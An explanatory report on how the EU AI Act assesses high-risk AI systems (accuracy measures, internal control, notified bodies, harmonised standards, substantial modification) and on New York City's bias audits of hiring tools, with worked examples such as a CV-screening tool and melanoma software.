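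A provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before launch, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry, so outsiders can see which description the provider relied on but not why the provider thought it fit.

### What the system must do

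Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 8, how these requirements apply depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

| Article | Requirement | In the case of the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing risks | Consider whether the tool rejects good applicants with career breaks |
| 10 | Use suitable, representative data and examine it for bias | Check that older applicants appear in the training data |
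| 11 | Write technical documentation before launch | Describe the design, data, tests and limits |
| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | Log the scores and the version that produced them |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it is weak |
| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let a recruiter understand and overrule a score |
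| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make few enough mistakes, including on unusual CVs |

Article 17 adds a quality management system, and Article 72 requires post-market monitoring.

To check for bias, the firm may need data on applicants, such as their ethnicity, that EU data protection law restricts. The new Article 4a allows providers to use such data when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must protect the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Providers in the EU will therefore have a legal basis for using real data instead of guessing ethnicity from names, as some British firms did. They will still have to obtain the data.

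The firm may also have built its tool on another company's language model, whose training data it has never seen. Under the amended Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply. The quality of the firm's assessment could depend a lot on what it negotiates.

### What counts as accurate enough

The AI Act sets no numerical pass mark like the limit on the head injury criterion in crash tests. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", where accuracy broadly means how well the system does its job. A CV-screening tool that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants would not breach any numerical limit in the Act.

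*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes four choices that this leaves to the provider. Its example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The provider has to choose what to measure, and accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. One skin cancer app advertised an accuracy of 99.8%. If 20 out of 10,000 users have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right about the other 9,980. Its accuracy is also 99.8%, but it misses every cancer. Two more useful measures here are *recall*, the share of melanomas that the software finds, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that turn out to be melanoma.

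It must then balance these measures against each other. Suppose that 100 patients have melanoma. Model A finds 95 of them but sends 950 people to a dermatologist, so its recall is 95% and its precision 10%. Model B finds 70 and sends only 175 people, so its recall is 70% and its precision 40%. (These numbers are invented.) Developers often combine the two measures into one F-score:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

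Here *P* is precision, *R* is recall, and a higher *β* gives more weight to recall. With *β* = 1, model A scores 0.18 and model B scores 0.51. With *β* = 2, they score 0.35 and 0.61. Model A scores higher only when *β* exceeds about 4.5. A provider could therefore truthfully report a better F-score for model B, even though it misses six times as many cancers as model A. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that reporting each measure separately makes such a choice easier to see.

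The result also depends on the test data. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so a test with few pictures of dark skin shows little about how well the software works for patients with dark skin. A developer can get the overall proportions of women and of Black patients right and still have hardly any Black women in the test data. If some pictures of a patient go into the training data and others into the test data, the software may also appear to work better on new patients than it does.

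Last, the provider has to choose the threshold. If a hospital wants to use the software in place of dermatologists' check-ups, the software should presumably do better than they do. If it only helps family doctors decide whom to refer, a lower standard may be enough. The provider also has to decide whether to compare the software with an average dermatologist or the best one, and whether it must reach the threshold for every group of patients.

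The technical documentation must list the measures, justify them and give the accuracy for specific groups. An assessor can therefore challenge a poor justification, but the documentation may still omit the most revealing figure. In the earlier example, for instance, accuracy by group would not have shown how much more often the CV tool rejected qualified people in group B.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work, because high-risk uses are so varied and people disagree about which errors are acceptable. This is a good argument against a single threshold for all high-risk AI, but a weaker one against a threshold for each use. Regulators set a limit on chest compression in car crash tests, even though the same limit would make no sense for lifts. The EU's rules for self-driving vehicles at least give companies a benchmark, the manually driven vehicle.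 The AI Act has no equivalent, even for melanoma software, which could be compared with dermatologists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standards to concentrate on how providers choose and document their measures, and to leave the difficult judgements to the providers.

### Four systems and who assesses them

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment, and the answer is different for each of the following systems.

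The firm with the CV tool must use internal control, as must providers in every area of Annex III except biometrics. This rule covers software for grading exams, scoring borrowers or helping officials examine asylum claims. A provider can hire an outside auditor, but the Act does not require one. The European Commission can later extend the notified body procedure, or parts of it, to these areas, according to its *Article 43* page. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

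A provider of face recognition software that compares people in a crowd with a watchlist may need an assessment by a notified body. (Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when unlocking a phone, is not in this category.) The provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or, where these are not available, the Commission's "common specifications". Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing updated that month, *AI Act* (2025). Until the others appear, a provider will normally need the outside assessment. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

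This arrangement rewards providers that follow the standards by letting them assess themselves. But if the standards mostly describe how to test a system, a provider could follow them all and then decide for itself that a mediocre result was good enough.

For *AI in a medical device*, the maker follows the procedure in medical device law, and the assessment also covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, so the maker avoids two separate procedures. The same applies if the device is also on the Annex III list, as software for prioritising emergency patients may be. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited.

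AI in a car is outside these procedures, even when it counts as high-risk under Article 6. Annex I lists medical devices, toys and lifts in Section A and cars and aircraft in Section B, and Articles 9 to 15 and 43 do not apply directly to Section B. Legislators are instead supposed to build the requirements into vehicle law, but Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for that. For now, a robotaxi company has to follow the approval procedure for self-driving vehicles, which involves much more outside scrutiny than the Act's internal control procedure.

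During the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving all the product laws to Section B. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, recorded no support among them for this and warned that medical devices, toys and lifts would become "largely exempted from the high-risk rules". In the end, only the machinery law moved.

### Internal control, step by step

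The procedure for internal control is in *Annex VI*, which takes up less than a page. The provider

1. verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17,
2. examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and
3. verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its post-market monitoring, are consistent with that documentation.

Suppose the CV firm's documentation describes a test of rejection rates by age. In the second step, the firm decides whether the test and its result are good enough. In the third, it checks that its engineers developed the tool as the documentation describes.

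Annex VI does not require the firm to run new tests at this stage, or to give the assessment to people who did not build the tool. A firm could set up an independent internal team with the power to stop the launch, or it could approve its own paperwork in an afternoon. It would sign the same kind of declaration either way.

Much therefore depends on enforcement. National authorities can ask for the documentation, and most breaches of the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). But somebody has to notice a problem first, and rejected applicants see only their own result. EU vehicle law requires a minimum number of tests on cars already on the road, but the AI Act sets no such minimum for CV tools.

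### The notified body, step by step

An outside assessment is much more thorough. Under *Annex VII* of the AI Act, the provider of the face recognition software applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. This prevents the provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the most favourable answer, though it can still choose a body it expects to be lenient.

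The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system. It then examines the software's technical documentation, and its powers increase if the documents leave doubts.

The notified body can demand full access to the data that the provider used to train and test the software, as far as its assessment requires. If it finds, for example, that the test photographs included very few older women, it can ask for more evidence or tell the provider to run further tests on a better set. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

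A notified body can access the model, including its parameters, only as a last resort. It has to make a reasoned request and show that it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to verify conformity. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. This restriction protects the provider's most valuable asset, but an assessor will find it difficult to show that other methods are not enough if the software has a fault that those methods don't reveal.

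The notified body issues a certificate if the system conforms; otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

After the launch, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system. It can also visit the places where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run further tests on software it has already certified.

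### Certificate, declaration and CE marking

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems in Annex III and five years for AI in products. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment. Internal control does not produce a certificate.

Under either procedure, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for meeting the requirements. It then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. For software, the marking can be digital. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters. An employer who sees a CE marking without a number on a CV tool can tell that the provider did its own assessment.

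Providers of Annex III systems must also register them in the EU database before launch. Much of the database will be public, but entries on police, migration and border control systems go into a restricted section. Registration should help journalists and researchers find out which systems exist, but not how many mistakes they make.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. The Act defines such a modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Examples in the preamble include a new operating system and a new software architecture.

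Suppose the CV firm replaces the language model inside its tool. The direction of racial bias can reverse between generations of models, so the firm should probably treat the replacement as a substantial modification. But under internal control, the firm decides that itself. Under the notified body procedure, the provider must report such a change, and the notified body decides whether to start a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

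For a system that keeps learning after launch, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation. A vague promise to update the model regularly is probably not enough under this wording, but the Act does not set a required level of detail.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives an example of how hard these judgements can be. A hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then brings in many more older patients than the developers had expected. The provider retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how the software explains its results. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make further changes. Overall accuracy remains stable,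 and the provider insists it is still the same system. The clinicians think it is a different one, and some no longer trust it.

Ferrario borrows a test from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same if it has the same function, must meet the same requirements (for accuracy, fairness, explanations and so on), and meets them to the same overall degree. By this test, the triage system is probably a new one, because the provider added requirements for fairness and explanations. Under the Act, the answer depends on whether the changes affected compliance and whether the provider had planned them. Stable accuracy doesn't show that compliance was unaffected, because Articles 10, 13 and 14 also cover bias, information and human oversight.

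Ferrario's test has the advantage of requiring the provider to state in advance what it will hold constant. Its weakness is the overall score, in which better explanations could offset worse treatment of one group of patients, a trade-off that crash tests don't allow.

If the hospital's engineers make changes that amount to a substantial modification, the hospital legally becomes the provider and has to assess the system. The original provider must then normally hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give the hospital technical access for testing.

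Twelve hospitals in the country license the software. If one discovers a dangerous fault, the authorities need to know whether the other eleven use the same system. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for this either. He recommends that providers describe the intended purpose more precisely and report on each requirement in a standard form, so that authorities could at least compare the versions.

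### Objections to the procedures

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, think the notified body procedure largely suits AI. It covers both the system and the organisation, and it continues after launch. They object that so few systems go through it. Under internal control, the provider only has to check its quality management system once, with no equivalent of the notified body's later audits. This is a serious weakness when a system keeps learning or is too opaque for a single inspection to reveal much.

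Providers must still monitor their systems after launch, and the authorities can intervene, but monitoring by the provider doesn't supply the independent check that is missing. Notified bodies may not have the capacity to assess every hiring tool and exam grader in Europe, so the Commission could extend only parts of Annex VII to these systems. For instance, it could require periodic outside audits of the provider without a full review of every tool.

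Their second objection concerns AI in products, which counts as high-risk only if older product law already requires a third-party assessment. Legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind. They sorted medical devices by features such as invasiveness, and boats partly by size. Adding AI to a product in a low class can create dangers that the class doesn't reflect, but the AI Act doesn't move the product into a higher one.

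Under medical device law, software whose bad advice could kill a patient normally belongs in the highest risk class. If the software is custom-made and not implanted, however, device law does not require a third-party assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply either.

The argument for borrowing the classes is that makers avoid duplicate assessments and can use procedures they already know. Some product laws also address AI directly. The EU's machinery law, for instance, requires outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. But Jacobs and colleagues found no comparable rule in most of the other laws, and the 2026 amendment did not close the gap for custom-made devices.

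They also warned that, where product law relies on quality assurance alone, a draft of that amendment could have let a notified body approve a well-run company without anyone testing its AI. The original Act let notified bodies examine the AI inside a product but did not always require them to assess the maker's quality management system. The Commission's proposal would have added that assessment but deleted the sentence that gave notified bodies their powers over the AI itself.

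The final text avoids this. The adopted Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires an assessment of the quality management system and adds the periodic audits. It also keeps the notified body's access to data, its power to demand or run tests, its access to the model as a last resort, and the rule on retraining. If product law lets makers who follow harmonised standards avoid the notified body, they can still do this, but only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

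*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) raises a more radical objection, that the result of the assessment has the wrong form. It argues that a certificate should state a maximum failure rate, the mix of situations it applies to, the level of confidence and an expiry date. For example, to certify that a system fails in fewer than 5% of cases, an assessor might test 400 cases and pass the system only if it fails in no more than 11. A system whose true failure rate is 5% or more would then have at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

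A good overall result can hide frequent failures in a small group. Suppose a system fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of all cases, and in 2% of the rest. It would still pass the 400-case test about 85% of the time. According to deVadoss, a reliable guarantee for that group would take 312 cases from it, which would mean testing 31,200 cases in total unless the assessor sought out its members.

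The provider's description of how people will use the system matters just as much. In deVadoss's simulations, letting the party seeking certification exaggerate the share of easy cases raised the pass rate of systems that failed too often from 0.2% to 46%. A penalty for descriptions that did not match actual use removed most of this effect. Repeated attempts are another danger. When simulated firms sought certification 24 times, with some of their systems exactly at the failure limit, a fixed test wrongly certified at least one system in 23% of the sequences. These simulations show how the statistics behave, but they do not estimate how often real providers would cheat.

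Article 44 limits how long a notified body's certificate is valid, so he is wrong that the Act's assessments never expire. His complaint does apply to internal control, where the declaration for an unchanged CV-screening tool has no end date. The Act doesn't require a stated level of confidence under either procedure. Adding an expiry date would be easy, but adding a failure rate would be much harder, at least in hiring, because somebody would first have to decide which rejected applicants the tool should have accepted.

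## The standards and assessors behind the EU procedure

The AI Act requires the firm with the CV tool to use suitable data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't describe a test for either. That detail should come from *harmonised standards*, which private standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, limiting product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards. Most of the standards for high-risk AI are not finished.

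### From the law to a presumption of conformity

The process begins with a formal request from the Commission, which in May 2023 asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. The national bodies appoint experts to a joint committee, JTC 21, which drafts the standards. National bodies and other interested parties comment on a finished draft in an *enquiry*, and the draft then normally goes to a formal vote.

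After that, the European Commission reviews the standard, a process it described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Officials use a checklist to confirm, among other things, that the standard agrees with the law, is clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices, and describes tests that other people can reproduce. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise.

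Following a standard is voluntary. The CV firm could use its own methods, but it would then have to show that they satisfy the law. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. By contrast, a government agency wrote the American crash standard, and every carmaker has to meet it.

### What EN 18286 requires

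The first standard to get through this process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes part of the draft that went to enquiry in October 2025. Under that draft, the CV firm first lists the systems its quality management covers and the legal requirements that apply to them, then writes a strategy for meeting those requirements. For each requirement, it chooses whether to rely on a cited standard, a Commission common specification, another standard, or its own technical solution. The firm also needs procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after launch and serious incidents. Managers have to assign responsibilities and review whether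 the procedures work.

The draft standard EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, including its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, also includes customers' expectations. If a CV tool halved an employer's workload but unfairly rejected older applicants, the employer's satisfaction would not count in the tool's favour under EN 18286.

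A similar difference explains why the Commission didn't simply use ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard under which companies could already be certified. The Commission found that the standard had a different overall objective and a fundamentally different concept of risk. The draft EN 18286 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment. A firm could manage its risk of lawsuits well and still expose many applicants to unfair rejection.

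To check whether it has controlled risks to people's rights, the firm can consult those affected, run tests under real conditions or bring in independent experts. For a hiring tool, it could consult a trade union or an organisation for disabled jobseekers. The draft presents these methods as options, and its annex on consultation only gives guidance.

EN 18286 has a much narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggested when it announced that the standard "changes everything". The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17(1), which lists the parts of a quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to write the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. It doesn't cover the later part of Article 11 that sets out what the documentation must contain. If the CV firm follows EN 18286,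 authorities will presume that it has the right procedures and a current file, but not that its data are representative, that recruiters can oversee the tool, or that the tool is accurate enough.

### The missing standards

The Commission originally wanted all the standards by April 2025. It updated its request in June 2025 with a new deadline, which the Council of the European Union gives as August 2026. The European Parliament's briefing gives August 2025, which is probably a mistake because it would have left only two months. JTC 21 missed the deadline whichever date is correct.

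Some of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on a draft standard if the enquiry went well, a measure they called exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. Providers would get a standard sooner, but it could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

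Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, lists what JTC 21 was still working on in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), have Slovenian editions dated 1 July. The table matches the main drafts with the articles they mostly concern.

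| Draft | Subject | Article | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Slovenian edition, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
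| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Slovenian edition, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

All of these were still unfinished in October. The 2026 amendment will add to the work, because it requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the older product laws, so that makers can comply with both at once.

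### What the gap means for a biometric provider

The CV firm can assess itself without the missing standards, but the provider of the face recognition software needs them to avoid a notified body. Under Article 43(1), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the standards must concern the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 hardly helps, since it is almost entirely about Article 17.

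The provider therefore needs the Commission to cite most of the standards in the table before the rules apply on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took about a year from its enquiry draft to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, but any draft that entered enquiry after November 2026 would be too late. Skipping the formal vote could shorten the process. But EN 18286 could build on established quality management standards, and a standard for measuring bias may be harder to agree on.

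The Commission might also restrict a citation if it found part of a standard inadequate. The provider would then need a notified body for that part. Common specifications could fill the gap, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It was considering guidance instead, which would help providers understand the law but not let them avoid a notified body. A provider that wants to launch in December 2027 would be unwise to count on internal control.

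### A trial with an emotion recognition system

Providers can still test their systems without harmonised standards. Buscemi and colleagues, for instance, compiled a set of checks from existing standards, auditing manuals and research. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) reports the results of taking a system through a full cycle of assessment, repair and reassessment.

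Their system was part of an art installation called RIOT. A visitor watches a film while a webcam records their face. Software classifies their expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes in response. The AI Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk biometric use and mostly bans it in workplaces and schools.

Autischer and colleagues used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for their assessment. The catalogue is a long questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they ran out of time for other areas that also carried medium risk.

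The original software was no longer under development, so they rebuilt its model. The rebuilt version was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four emotions. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. They also measured its *entropy*, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln p_i$$

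Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to emotion *i*. If the model assigns 100% to one emotion, *H* is 0. If it assigns 25% to each emotion, *H* is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model's entropy was 1.38, so its stated probabilities were nearly equal. Documentation that reported only accuracy would have omitted this.

The images also lacked information on people's race, gender or age, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for different groups. Autischer and colleagues used another program to estimate these characteristics from the faces. They added a third set of images, created altered copies that simulated poor lighting and head coverings, and trained a much larger model.

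The new model was right 68% of the time, above the assessment's minimum of 60%. Its accuracy is not strictly comparable with the old model's, because the mix of images had changed. Average confidence rose to 79% and entropy fell to 0.53, which was treated as a gain in reliability. But confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. The old model was right about twice as often as its confidence suggested, while the new one appears to be overconfident by about ten percentage points.

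Accuracy by race ranged from about 62% for African-American faces to nearly 70% for Caucasian ones, a gap Autischer and colleagues considered acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. They found no further training data for the older group and reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both reliability and fairness, but wrote that the age gap would need a solution before the system was put to other uses.

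The exercise improved the software, and measuring more than accuracy exposed faults that the earlier documentation had missed. But the assessors had built the system themselves, and they decided which gaps were tolerable. The demographic labels were also estimates, similar to the guesses based on people's names that the British regulator had criticised in recruitment tools.

Passing would not make the installation legally compliant. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity. The trial covered two of six areas and did not include a quality management system, post-market monitoring or an EU declaration of conformity. Because emotion recognition is a biometric use, a provider without harmonised standards would also need a notified body. Autischer and colleagues accept that the catalogue can't replace the legal procedure, but recommend using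 the catalogue to prepare for it.

### How an assessor becomes a notified body

An assessor that wants to certify the face recognition software applies to the *notifying authority* of the member state where it is based. It must show that it is independent of the providers it assesses, has liability insurance, protects confidential information and employs enough people who understand the relevant kinds of AI. An accreditation certificate can help prove this, but the assessor may submit other evidence instead.

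If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited, or two months if the assessor relied on other evidence. If no one objects, the assessor can start work as a notified body. The notification specifies which types of AI system the body may assess, so one that qualifies for emotion recognition isn't automatically allowed to certify lift controls.

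Accreditation is therefore a step towards designation, but some companies' announcements don't clearly distinguish the two. The testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March that it was the first to be accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act. The Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by physical or behavioural traits. DEKRA wrote that it was now "authorized" to assess such systems. But under the Act it can issue certificates as a notified body only after a notifying authority has designated it and the period for objections has passed. A provider can check a company's status in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

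A shortage of assessors has already delayed the certification of medical devices in the EU. A stricter medical device law took effect in 2021, and existing notified bodies had to qualify again under it. Too few did so in time to reassess all the devices already on sale, so in 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. AI adds to the work of these same notified bodies, which must now find staff who can judge training data and software as well as implants and scanners.

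To reduce the burden, the 2026 amendment lets a body that assesses medical devices, toys or lifts submit a single application for both the product law and the AI Act, and go through one combined assessment. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this is possible only where the product law allows it. Existing notified bodies can assess the AI in products before they have their new designation, provided that authorities have already checked their independence and certain other qualifications. This keeps assessments from stopping suddenly, but it doesn't increase the number of experts. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect.

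The amendment also makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI models, responsible for some third-party assessments before launch (Article 75(1e)). These cover systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model or that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. AI in regulated products is excluded, which leaves mainly biometric systems. For example, if the developer of a large language model used it to build software that infers customers' emotions, the developer would apply to the Commission for any outside assessment it needed.

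The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, and it can withdraw them from a body that does them badly. This should make it harder for the largest companies to pick a lenient assessor, though they still pay the notified body directly.

### What compliance costs

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. These forecasts predate the standards, and the cost for a particular firm could be much higher. A supporting study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000.

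A medical device company already has a quality management system and can extend it, whereas a start-up with one CV tool may have to build its own. The 2026 amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies have to accept, and lets some of these companies simplify parts of their quality management. These changes reduce paperwork, but testing a model on enough people from each group costs a small company about as much as a large one.

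### Who should write the standards

A technical standard can involve judgements about people's rights. Suppose the standard on bias allowed accuracy to differ between racial groups by up to eight percentage points. The emotion recognition system would pass, and JTC 21 would have decided how much worse a system may work for some people than for others.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that the public should therefore be able to see who writes them and what happens at the meetings. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted experts to disclose their employers and consultants to disclose their clients.

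The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the technical content, but that it monitors their work and decides whether to cite the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. The Commission argued that companies should take an active part because industry has the necessary expertise and will have to apply the standards. EU-funded organisations for consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment also participate. The small businesses' organisation leads the working group on quality and risk management.

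The Commission also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates the committee, but a headcount doesn't show who writes the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledged that the organisations it funds still struggle with the cost and length of the process. Outsiders can't easily check the experts' interests, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

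The Court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission distinguished drafts from cited standards, arguing that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. But the committee has already made the important choices by the time a standard is cited. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

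The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. That decision concerns the Commission's conduct, and people can still reasonably object to private committees making such choices. If the standards left out numerical limits, each provider would choose its own, so elected politicians still wouldn't make the decision. Common specifications would bring the decision closer to elected politicians, because the Commission adopts these itself with the involvement of the member states. The Commission has said it will reconsider writing them if the finished standards are inadequate.

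## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City has required an outside audit of hiring tools since July 2023, and its rules specify what the auditor must calculate. The EU, by contrast, will let the firm with the CV tool assess itself and choose its own measures of accuracy. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audit only has to compare how often a tool advances applicants of different sexes and races, and the law lets an employer keep using the tool whatever the result.

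### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about job applicants or candidates for promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces the employer's judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, read this condition narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

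Suppose two employers license the same CV tool. One interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores. The other weights the score at 30%, a skills test at 30% and a recruiter's opinion at 40%. Only the first employer, which relies on the score alone, needs an audit. Applicants can't tell which kind of employer they are dealing with.

The duties fall on the employer, which has usually licensed the tool from a vendor and may never have seen its training data. The employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Auditors are not independent if they helped to develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

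The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The law lets applicants ask for an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rule the employer doesn't have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

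An audit expires after a year, but neither the law nor the rule requires a new one when the vendor changes the software. A vendor could replace the language model inside its CV tool in February, and employers could rely on January's audit until the following January.

### How the auditor calculates the ratio

For a tool that decides who goes forward, the auditor starts with the *selection rate* of each category of applicants:

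$$\text{selection rate}=\frac{\text{applicants in the category who move forward}}{\text{all applicants in the category}}$$

The *impact ratio* compares this rate with that of the most successful category:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

The auditor makes this comparison by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 applicants and includes only two racial groups to keep it short.

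| Category | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 240 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 205 | 41% | 0.85 |
| White | 600 | 285 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0.84 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

Black women have an impact ratio of 0.70 (35% divided by 50%). The separate figures for sex and race don't show how badly Black women did.

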